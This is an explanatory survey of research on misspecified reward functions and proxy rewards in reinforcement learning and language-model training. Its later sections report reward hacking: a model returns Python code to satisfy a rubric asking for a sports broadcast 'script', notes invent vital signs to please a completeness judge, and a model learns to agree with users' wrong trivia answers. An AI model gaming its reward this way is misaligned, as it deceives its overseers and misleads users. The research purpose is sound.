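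Two hypothetical cars train in a simulator every night, and each halves its crash risk every week, starting from 20%. On each of ten weekly trips, a car either drives or stays parked, whichever has the higher expected return at its current risk. The first car, whose return for a crash is −50, starts driving in the second week, when its risk is 10%. The second, whose return for a crash is −990, stays parked until the sixth week, when its risk is about 0.6%. From the second week through the fifth, the first car would have almost two crashes on average (10 × (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125)). Both cars end up with the same policy, so a test at the end of training would show no difference between them.

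The reward function can also affect which mistakes an agent makes while exploring. Suppose the car in the three-action task takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(reward/5). With the person's rewards of 10 for going home, 5 for stopping at the corner and −50 for hitting the wall, it goes home on 73% of trips, stops at the corner on 27% and almost never hits the wall. If the rewards for stopping at the corner and hitting the wall are swapped, it still goes home on 73% of trips but hits the wall on the other 27%. This difference depends on how the agent explores. If it sometimes picks an action completely at random, those random actions hit the wall equally often under both reward functions.

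If a car learns only by driving, a strict crash penalty can keep it parked permanently. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* points out that the right penalty during training depends on how good the current policy is. In the example, driving at crash risk q beats parking only if the penalty is below 10(1 − q)/q. This limit is 10 for a beginner who crashes half the time, 90 at a risk of 10% and 990 at a risk of 1%. Even the lenient penalty of 50 would keep the beginner parked, but a penalty below 10, which would let the beginner practise, is far too small for a competent driver.

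### When a different reward works better

A reward function that misstates the task may be useful for training. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) studies this systematically, starting from a measure of what the designer wants, called fitness. For a given agent and range of environments, it defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads the agent to the highest average fitness over its life, including the time it spends learning.

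The Hungry-Thirsty agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid, with food and water in two randomly chosen corners. It learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. The experiment covered 3,240 reward functions, each with the learning settings that worked best for it.

Some of these functions were the true measure in different units, but many others beat the best of those throughout the agent's life. The best function overall was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] for the states hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. Under this function, a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 for each step on which it is also thirsty. Under the true measure, drinking is rewarded only later, when the agent eats, so the agent needs a lot of experience to learn that water is useful. With the penalty for thirst,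 drinking raises the agent's reward immediately.

Every function that outperformed the true measure penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some functions rewarded the agent so much for not being thirsty that it ate too little.

The winning function would do badly in a test on poor runs. For a run of 200 steps, the undiscounted return is −2 + 0.51n − 0.04t, where n is the number of fed steps, none of them thirsty, and t is the number of steps on which the agent is both hungry and thirsty. A run with three fed steps and 150 hungry and thirsty ones gets about −6.5, while a run with no fed steps and 20 hungry and thirsty ones gets −2.8. The function ranks the second run higher, although it is the worse one. The human-written functions had the same fault, yet this function was the best of the 3,240 for this agent.

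A second experiment shows that preferences the designer doesn't have can be useful too. An agent can eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes hold no food for the first 10,000 steps, so all behaviour in that period has zero fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent more reward for opening a box than for other behaviour that left it hungry. The agent practised on the empty boxes and collected food at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared, while an agent rewarded according to fitness had to start learning then.

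Singh and colleagues found that a less accurate ranking can improve lifetime performance, the measure on which Muslimani and colleagues base their objection. This challenges the objection. However, the search needed the true measure to score every candidate, so a designer who has only a proxy can't run it. The function it selects may also suit only one kind of learner, like the functions that Booth and colleagues tested with different discount factors.

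### The benefit depends on the agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit changes as an agent becomes more capable. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead and may need to look up to eight steps ahead to find a way to the worm.

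They added a bonus for actions that the bird hadn't taken recently in the same state, and searched for the best balance between the bonus and the reward for eating. No reward function can help a bird that doesn't plan, because it moves at random, and a bird that plans eight steps ahead already acts optimally with the designer's reward. Between these extremes the bonus helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

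In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Best reward with the bonus | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did much worse than one that moved at random. The best alternative reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989. These weights badly misdescribe the task, because they can rank a bird that never eats above one that eats regularly. A bird that repeats each action every 20 steps and never eats gets about 0.94 per step, while one that repeats each action and eats a worm every 10 steps gets about 0.90. The wrong ranking does no harm here because the bird also finds worms as it searches widely.

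Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward function that differs from the designer's. If so, the case for a deliberately misaligned reward weakens as agents improve. An agent without limits also avoids the unreachable-optimum problem, since it can always find the best policy.

Abel and colleagues distinguish two uses of a reward function, defining a task and giving hints that make the task easier to learn. They study only the first. Poor agreement with a person's ranking is a serious fault in a reward function that defines the task, but may not be in one that only gives hints. Knox recommends writing an aligned reward function first and adding any hints as a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the return from hints rises while the return from the task falls.

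### How policy gradient moves probability

Singh and Sorg found useful reward functions by searching for them, which gives a designer no way to predict which errors will help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a more general answer for *policy gradient*, the main method for training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that increases the average proxy reward fastest.

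For a single prompt, a language model's policy gives a probability to every possible output. In a *softmax policy*, each output y has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e^logit. In the simplest case, where the outputs share no features, training changes the logits at the rate

change in logit of y = π(y) × (r(y) − V).

Here π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the policy's current average proxy reward. An output's logit therefore falls if its reward is below average. Above the average, how fast the logit rises depends as much on probability as on reward, so a common output that is slightly better than average can gain faster than a rare one that is much better.

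The main demonstration by Shang and colleagues has five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. In one version, the best output starts with a probability of 5%, the middling one with 50% and each bad one with 15%, so the average reward is 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0. If the policy trains on the true reward, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the middling output's rises eight times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

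Probabilities must add up to 1, so an output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit. The table shows how fast the probabilities change at the start of training, first with the true rewards and then with a proxy that gives the middling output a reward of −1.

| Output | Starting probability | Rate with the true rewards | Rate with −1 for the middling output |
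|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | −0.004 | +0.006 |
| Middling | 0.50 | +0.133 | −0.012 |
| Three bad outputs together | 0.45 | −0.128 | +0.005 |

With entirely correct rewards, the best output becomes less likely. The policy soon produces the middling output almost every time and then barely changes. Suppose the middling output has a probability of 99% and the best output has 1%. The average reward is then 0.802, only just above the middling output's reward, and the best output is rare. Its probability therefore grows at a rate of only about 0.00004, roughly 150 times slower than at the start of training with the proxy.

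The proxy avoids this by giving the middling output a lower reward. Only the best output is then above the average, so the policy moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern, with a shorter delay, when the best output started at 10% or 15%. They also found it when the policy learned from sampled outputs instead of exact averages.

They also prove that the delay can be as long as you like if the best output starts out rare enough. With these rewards, the proof needs extreme conditions: the best output must start with a probability below roughly one in a million, and the bad outputs must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The simulations meet neither condition, so they are the better evidence that the problem can occur at ordinary probabilities.

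Whether the proxy's error is beneficial also depends on what the designer measures. Shang and colleagues measure the time until the policy is nearly optimal. At the start of training in the example, the average true reward rises at a rate of 0.23 when the agent trains on the true rewards and falls at about 0.009 when it trains on the proxy. The proxy is better if nobody uses the model until training ends, but if people use it while it learns, the quick improvement to 0.8 with the true rewards may matter more.

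### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The same reasoning sorts errors by their effect on training. In the table, "average" means the policy's average proxy reward at the start.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect | Can the best output still rank first? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets more reward than the best one | Reward hacking | No |
| A bad output gets a reward between the average and the best, and starts out likelier than the best | Training stalls on the bad output | Yes |
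| A middling output gets a low reward, and starts out likelier than the best | Training reaches the best output sooner | Yes |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong reward below the average | Little effect | Yes |
| A very unlikely output gets a wrong reward | Little effect for a limited time | Yes |

The second row matters for the dispute about optimal behaviour. Suppose the starting probabilities are the same, but the output that starts at 50% is bad, with a true reward of −1, and the proxy gives it 0.8. The proxy still ranks the best output first, so it has optimal-policy alignment. Training on the proxy follows the same path as in the "true rewards" column, and the policy spends a long time producing a bad output almost every time. If the developer stops training during that time, the result looks much like reward hacking, although the policy has never reached the proxy's optimum.

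When the proxy scores an output below the average, errors in that score are harmless unless the output is the best one. The average proxy reward never falls during this idealised training, so an output that starts below it stays below it, and its own reward keeps pushing its logit down. If the proxy puts the best output below the average, the policy moves away from the behaviour the designer wants.

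Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors on unlikely outputs hardly change the policy over a fixed training time. But this holds only for outputs whose starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as training time grows. A rare output with a very high proxy reward could still come to dominate the policy if training is long.

All of this assumes that raising one output's logit leaves the others unchanged. In a real language model, outputs share parameters, so training on one answer changes the probability of similar answers. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a list of features. When the middling and best outputs have opposing features, moving towards the middling one pushes the best one down, and the policy may never recover. When their features are similar, moving towards the middling output also helps the best one. If they are similar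 enough, mistakenly giving the middling output a low reward, which was beneficial under the earlier assumption, can stop the policy from ever settling on the best one.

The theory makes three more simplifications. It covers a single prompt with one complete output, so it leaves out tasks such as driving, where each action affects the next state. It assumes that training only adjusts the policy's weights on fixed features, whereas a neural network also learns new features. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, but real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples.

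### Does this help to choose a reward model?

A reward model is a learned proxy that gives scores to a language model's outputs. Developers usually judge it by *ranking accuracy*, the share of examples in which it scores the preferred output above every rejected one. All ranking errors count equally. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which also counts an example as correct if every rejected output scores below the language model's own average on that prompt. The condition is

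highest score of a rejected output < max(score of the preferred output, average score).

The average reward is estimated from ten outputs sampled from the language model. Suppose it is 3. If the reward model gives the preferred output 1 and the rejected one 2, ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both scores are below average and so neither output should become more likely. If the scores are 3.5 and 4, both measures count an error.

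They tested this with four small language models, with one to three billion parameters each. They trained each model with 13 different reward models, running each pairing three times, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then checked whether the more accurate reward models had produced larger gains in true reward. The table gives approximate rank correlations calculated from their published results.

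| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | Just under 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy was a clearly better guide for the two Llama models and almost no better or worse for the others. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation can easily be off by 0.3 by chance, so even the improvements are uncertain. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another dataset and another reward model as the true reward. Giving more weight to outputs that the language model was likely to produce didn't help consistently.

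For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical, so nearly all errors still count under harm-aware accuracy. This is probably because Qwen3-1.7B-Base was not trained to follow instructions, so its own outputs would score poorly and few rejected outputs in the dataset would fall below its average score.

Neither ordinary accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted how differently one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, would affect two language models. It raised OLMo's true reward by 0.28, more than any of the other 12 reward models did. With the smaller Llama model, it lowered the true reward by 1.9, while the others all raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in both cases, because that measure doesn't depend on the language model. Its harm-aware accuracy was also about 85% in both cases.

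Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the correlations are so weak. A ranking doesn't show how much better one output is than another, and the test data may not include the outputs that matter during training. The second reason fits their finding that accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark with different prompts, predicted the outcome of training much less well.

### Credit for half-right answers

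Shang and colleagues tested partial credit for language models by adding two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward function gave 0.5 for each constraint the output met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

An invented example shows why partial credit can backfire. Suppose the model meets an easy constraint 60% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, independently. It then meets both 3% of the time and only the easy one 57% of the time. If each constraint earns half the reward, the average reward is 0.325. If each group of outputs also behaves like a single output in the theory, the logit of the group that meets only the easy constraint rises at 0.57 × 0.175, or about 0.10, and that of the fully correct group at 0.03 × 0.675, or about 0.02. With all-or-nothing rewards, the average is 0.03, so only the fully correct group has a rising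 logit.

Qwen3-1.7B sometimes behaved this way. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. When it met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both reward functions tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, though. In the setting with unequal constraints, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither constraint. If fully correct answers are very rare, the model may not produce enough of them to learn from. For some pairs of constraints, the model quickly learned both with partial credit but failed with all-or-nothing rewards. Shang and colleagues chose pairs that illustrated the different outcomes, so their results show that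 each outcome can occur, but not how often.

A person may prefer a half-right answer to a useless one. An all-or-nothing reward function is misaligned with that preference because it scores both as equally bad, but it can still be a better training signal than a function that gives partial credit.

### Errors that matter early and then stop mattering

If the theory holds beyond single outputs, whether a misranked pair matters depends on the agent's average return when training starts. In the Hungry-Thirsty examples, the reward function [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] gave a poor run a return of 18.5 and a very poor run a return of 39, although the poor run had more fed steps. Suppose each run is a single output and an untrained agent's average return is 25. The very poor run is above the average and the poor run is below it, so training moves the agent towards the worse run. If the agent's average is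 60 instead, both runs are below it and the error has almost no effect.

A designer who trains an agent from scratch has more reason to worry about how the reward function ranks poor behaviour than one who starts with a capable policy. Errors matter most when they score common bad behaviour above the policy's current average. A language model that already answers most questions reasonably well gives little probability to terrible answers, and most of them score below its average. As the model improves, fewer wrongly scored answers remain above that average, which is one reason to expect accuracy on the best outputs to matter more.

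A limited agent may never reach that stage. Under the example reward function, the car with poor cameras can't get an average return above 4, which is its return for driving with a 10% crash risk. However long the car trains, the return from that gamble never falls below the car's average, so the mistake of ranking the gamble above staying parked keeps mattering.

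## Is accuracy on the best behaviour what matters most?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that when developers train a language model on an imperfect proxy reward, most of the damage comes from errors in scoring the best outputs. If they are right, a developer with limited time should check whether the reward function can tell an excellent answer from a merely great one. How it ranks bad answers would matter much less.

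### Training with a penalty for change

Developers usually start from a model that already writes usable answers, and they want to improve it without spoiling what it does well. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence.

The *KL divergence* measures how much training has changed the model. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly change is penalised, so a smaller β allows the model to change more.

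The policy that maximises this sum has a simple form:

new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(proxy reward/β).

Suppose β is 0.2 and proxy rewards run from 0 to 1. If one output scores 0.2 more than another, training multiplies its relative probability by e, or about 2.7. If one scores 1 and the other 0, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Training therefore gives far more weight to some parts of the scale than to others.

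### The theorem

Zhang and colleagues assume that the true rewards of the starting model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an output with a true reward of 0.8 is better than 80% of them. A model's average true reward is then its win rate, the chance that its answer beats the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The starting model's average is 0.5.

They describe the proxy by a map f from true reward to proxy reward. The proxy gives out the same evenly spread scores as the true reward, but it may give them to the wrong outputs. Their Theorem 1 states that the average true reward after training is

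∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du.

Here u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of outputs with that score. The formula averages these true rewards, using weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score.

The theorem also shows that the KL divergence doesn't depend on f. At β = 0.2 it is about 0.65 for every proxy of this kind, so comparing proxies at the same β is fair. The average proxy reward after training is also the same for all of them, about 0.81, so a developer who watches only the proxy reward during training can't tell a perfect proxy from a terrible one.

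Zhang and colleagues plot curves for several kinds of error. The figures in the table are new calculations from their formula, for β = 0.2 and for a weaker penalty, β = 0.05. "Reversed" means the proxy ranks the outputs within a group in exactly the wrong order but keeps the group in its place. In the last row, the worst tenth of outputs get the highest scores, and the rest move down in the correct order.

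| Error in the proxy | Pairs in the wrong order | Average true reward, β = 0.2 | Average true reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Bottom half reversed | 25% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Top half reversed | 25% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 81% | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Top tenth reversed | 1% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Worst tenth moved to the top | 18% | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Reversing the top half puts as many pairs in the wrong order as reversing the bottom half, but at β = 0.2 it does about 12 times as much harm. The mistakes are the same but half a point higher on the scale, which multiplies their weight by e^(0.5/0.2), or 12.2. With the weaker penalty, reversing the bottom half has almost no effect.

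In the row with the bottom nine tenths reversed, the proxy gets four pairs out of five wrong, yet the model trained with the weaker penalty reaches 0.84. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough to guide training. But this depends on how strongly the developer trains. At β = 0.2, only about 40% of the trained model's outputs come from the top tenth by proxy score, so the misranked remainder still affects the result, and the model ends up slightly worse than it started.

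### Better rubrics, better models

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for a particular prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. In one example, the prompt describes a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and two answers both scored 18 out of 20 under the first rubric. The rubric was then revised after a comparison of the two answers. The changes included a new criterion for whether the answer called for urgent imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

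GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from each prompt alone, then revised it after comparing pairs of answers. The pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a varied group of 16 strong models. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on each kind of rubric and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base won 4% to 11% of these comparisons, depending on the prompts.

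The table gives the win rates after training. Its last two columns show how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better, first for pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B and then for pairs from the untrained model.

| Rubric revised with | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
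| Nothing | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. Revising the rubrics with the great pair made them more accurate on stronger answers and slightly less accurate on weaker ones, and the models trained on them won more often. In longer training runs, models trained on the first rubrics or on rubrics revised with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Rubrics revised with several varied pairs delayed the decline.

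The last row fits less well. The rubrics that produced the best models were the most accurate on the weaker answers, while the rubrics from four great pairs were the most accurate on the stronger ones. With 1,000 prompts, differences of about one percentage point could easily be chance, so this doesn't refute the theory. It does mean that the experiment can't separate the benefit of accuracy on strong answers from the benefit of a better rubric overall. (The figures below 50% are not as bad as they look, because ties counted as errors.)

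GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreement between annotator and judge couldn't affect the comparison between rubrics. But if GPT-4.1 is biased towards some kind of answer, its rubrics can reward that kind of answer and its judgments will then count the result as an improvement. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

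However, HealthBench itself consists of rubrics, and rubrics can miss faults in an answer, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a different model on medical rubrics with a strong grader, then asked three leading language models to compare it with the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised faults.

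The judge in *Chasing the Tail* did not see the rubrics, so its win rates avoid this problem. Each kind of evidence partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, but neither comes from people reading the answers.

### High return under which reward?

The last two rows of the theorem table both concern outputs at the top of the proxy's ranking, but their results are very different. Reversing the order of the top tenth misranks good outputs relative to each other. At β = 0.2, this lowers the average true reward by only about 0.003. Even with almost no penalty, the average would still be close to 0.9, because the worst output in the top tenth is still very good.

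Moving the worst tenth of outputs to the top of the ranking causes a loss about 90 times as large at β = 0.2. With the weaker penalty, the average falls to 0.19, below the starting model's 0.5. Yet this proxy ranks the other 90% of outputs perfectly, so a developer who tested it only on good answers would find no error, no matter how many answers they used or how finely they graded them.

Both results follow from the theorem because its exponential weight falls on the proxy score, so what matters is the true quality of the outputs that the proxy scores highly. Zhang and colleagues describe this as accuracy where the true reward is high. One of their examples is a fully reversed proxy, which gives the worst outputs the highest scores. In their other examples, the errors only shuffle outputs within the top or bottom group, so the two descriptions agree. If the best tenth of outputs hold the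 top tenth of the scores, no high scores are left for poor outputs. Ranking the top correctly therefore requires every poor output to score below the best ones. The half-space test of Brown and colleagues also covers poor actions, since it compares the best action with every worse one.

In *reward hacking*, the two meanings of "high return" refer to different behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, under which a proxy is hacked if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy but optimising it leaves the agent with less true reward than it had at the start. The proxy that moves the worst tenth to the top meets both conditions when β is 0.05. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.46 on the starting model's outputs, and training on it lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to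 0.19. At β = 0.2 the average is still 0.51, so the same proxy doesn't yet count as hacked.

The problem comes from poor outputs with high proxy rewards. A check on good demonstrations can't detect it because those demonstrations contain no poor outputs.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument of *Chasing the Tail* to rubrics that change during training, and defines the high-reward region by proxy score. At each step, the method compares the model's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a good reference answer. In one case, a user had asked for the script of a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be "a script". The model returned Python code, which met this criterion, so the method added another that excluded programming scripts.

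Zhang and colleagues look for errors differently. They also pick the two highest-scoring answers for each comparison, but from a pool that strong models wrote. Such a pool is unlikely to contain Python code in place of a sports commentary, because the strong models, unlike the model in training, were not rewarded for exploiting the rubric.

Li and colleagues' method has two parts, one for each of the two errors at the top of the ranking. One part sharpens the distinction between the model's best answer and the reference answer, and the other repairs criteria that the model has exploited. They ran each part alone for 300 training steps and measured how often the model's answers beat the reference answers. With the original, fixed rubrics, this win rate peaked around step 100. With sharpening alone, it rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. With repair alone, it stayed fairly stable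 but levelled off lower. It kept improving to the end only when the two parts were combined.

Good examples are still useful in this method for comparison with high-scoring outputs. Two other language models audited the method's decisions about which answers were exploiting the rubric. Both models agreed with 95.2% of the decisions made with a reference answer and 65.3% of those made without one.

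In a related result, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models, which learn from preferences between answers, on pairs from different sources. Training on the starting model's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8% on health prompts, compared with 22.4% for training on great answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward model has to score what the model in training writes, and training it only on excellent answers from another model prepared it poorly for that.

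### What the theorem leaves out

In the theorem, a proxy's error depends only on true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. Real proxies often give higher scores to features that have little to do with quality, such as length or a confident tone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this by splitting the proxy reward into a true part and a spurious part. Optimising the proxy also selects for the spurious part, which can lower the rate of acceptable answers even though the proxy looked predictive before optimisation.

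The theorem's formula still holds after this change if f⁻¹(u) stands for the average true reward of all outputs with proxy score u. But ranking good outputs correctly is no longer enough. Suppose the proxy gives its top scores to every excellent answer and also to some answers that are polished but false. Training can't separate the two groups, because they have the same scores. To estimate the average true reward of the top-scoring outputs, a developer has to sample outputs by their proxy scores and include the bad ones.

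Assuming that true rewards are evenly spread hides another problem, because it amounts to measuring quality by rank. The step from a weak answer to a disastrous one then counts for no more than the step from a very good answer to an excellent one. In the driving example, a crash is 50 points worse than staying parked, while a safe drive is only 10 points better.

On the even scale at β = 0.2, reversing the bottom half of the proxy lowers the average only from 0.81 to 0.79, but it makes the worst outputs much more common. The worst hundredth of the starting model's outputs make up about one output in 2,900 after training on a correct proxy, and about one in 250, nearly 12 times as many, after training on the proxy with the bottom half reversed. If those outputs include dangerous medical advice, the person may care more about this change than about the average. Stronger training reduces the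 problem. At β = 0.05, the share with the bottom half reversed falls to about one in 120,000.

Muslimani and colleagues' objection therefore has some force even for an agent that has finished learning, as long as the penalty keeps the agent near its starting point. Such an agent still produces some poor outputs, and the proxy's ranking of poor behaviour helps determine which ones.

The theorem also describes only the end point of training, not the stalling on middling outputs that Shang and colleagues found along the way. It therefore can't show that errors lower in the ranking are harmless to a developer who stops training early, or to people who use the agent while it learns.

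### When ordinary data look fine

A developer might instead test the proxy on a large random sample of everything the starting model produces, good and bad. This test can miss errors on high-return behaviour that the starting model rarely produces. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) studies when a reward model with a low average error on its training data can still lead to a policy with high regret, which it calls an *error-regret mismatch*.

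A reward model can agree with the true reward almost everywhere and still give very high rewards to a bad policy whose behaviour hardly ever appears in the data. If that behaviour makes up one example in a million, an error as large as the whole reward scale adds only a millionth of that scale to the average error, but an agent that optimises the reward model will pursue the behaviour anyway.

Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain many harmful answers with low rewards. But people can write a harmful answer in countless styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will be almost absent from the data. The reward model may score an answer in one of these styles highly without visibly increasing its error.

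Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data give every possible action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest action, so in a realistic task it would be too small to achieve. If there are enough bad policies that share no behaviour with each other, no dataset can guarantee low regret at a fixed level of error, because it can't cover all of them well.

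They also prove that the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. For the usual method of learning from human preferences, the mismatch remains possible whenever every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, in which a rare output can never become common. In their setting, many other outputs always score nearly as high, so at β = 0.2 no output becomes more than about five times as likely as before.

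The results differ because they allow different scores. Fluri and colleagues allow a rare output to score far higher than all others. Suppose an output has a starting probability of one in a million and all the others have equal proxy rewards. With β = 0.2, this output would make up half of the trained model's outputs if its proxy reward were about 2.8 higher than theirs. The evenly spread scores in *Chasing the Tail* rule out such a gap.

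It is unclear how likely such gaps are in practice. Fluri and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which a single bad reward model makes a dataset count as unsafe, and they don't estimate how often training would produce one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If this happens slowly (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty with no more true reward than the starting model. If it happens quickly enough, optimal policies under a weaker penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true reward. The reward models they measured looked like the second, safer kind. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, which punishes large increases in an output's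 probability more severely than KL does.

Collecting more data of the usual kind helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If developers let the KL divergence grow beyond what log M supports, they risk training the model on the proxy's errors.

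### Looking where training will go

A more efficient approach is to label the outputs that the proxy would lead the model to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called *envelope sampling*, which samples from the outputs a model would favour if it trained on the uncorrected proxy, with extra weight on the less likely ones. An expert labels the sample, and the developer corrects the proxy before the real training begins.

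In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a second language model judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes for listing vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the writer had invented them. Notes with several invented vital signs were rare at first, so a small sample of ordinary notes was unlikely to reveal the judge's error. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge with eight labelled notes, taken either from the starting model's ordinary output or from the envelope, and then trained the writer on each version of the judge.

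| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after a correction with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after a correction with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored higher for completeness, so the original judge would have counted both as improvements. The quality scores came from a stronger language model, not doctors. Eight notes is also a very small sample, although the results are averages over three training runs.

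A second experiment shows how much the choice of sample can matter. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising the judge's score raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost every label confirmed a correct answer. When the 256 labels were on envelope samples instead, it was 2.1%.

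There were only 116 possible answers to label, two for each of 58 questions. Covering them all took more than 14,000 samples from the starting model's ordinary outputs, but about 450 with the envelope. A real language model has far too many possible outputs to cover completely. The theory behind the method also assumes that the proxy is already fairly close to the true reward, which a developer usually can't verify.

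## How can agreement over the whole range be measured?

Labelling the outputs that a proxy favours reveals little about how it ranks everything else. A developer may need to know this too, for example because the agent learns in use or may never become very good. The most direct check is to compare the proxy's ranking with a person's. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of Muslimani and colleagues turns this comparison into a single score.

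### Counting pairs

The person compares pairs of trajectories or trajectory distributions, and either prefers one of the two or considers them equally good. The tester works out which has the higher expected return under the reward function, then counts four kinds of pair:

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
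- X₀ is the number that tie under the reward function but not for the person.
- Y₀ is the number that tie for the person but not under the reward function.

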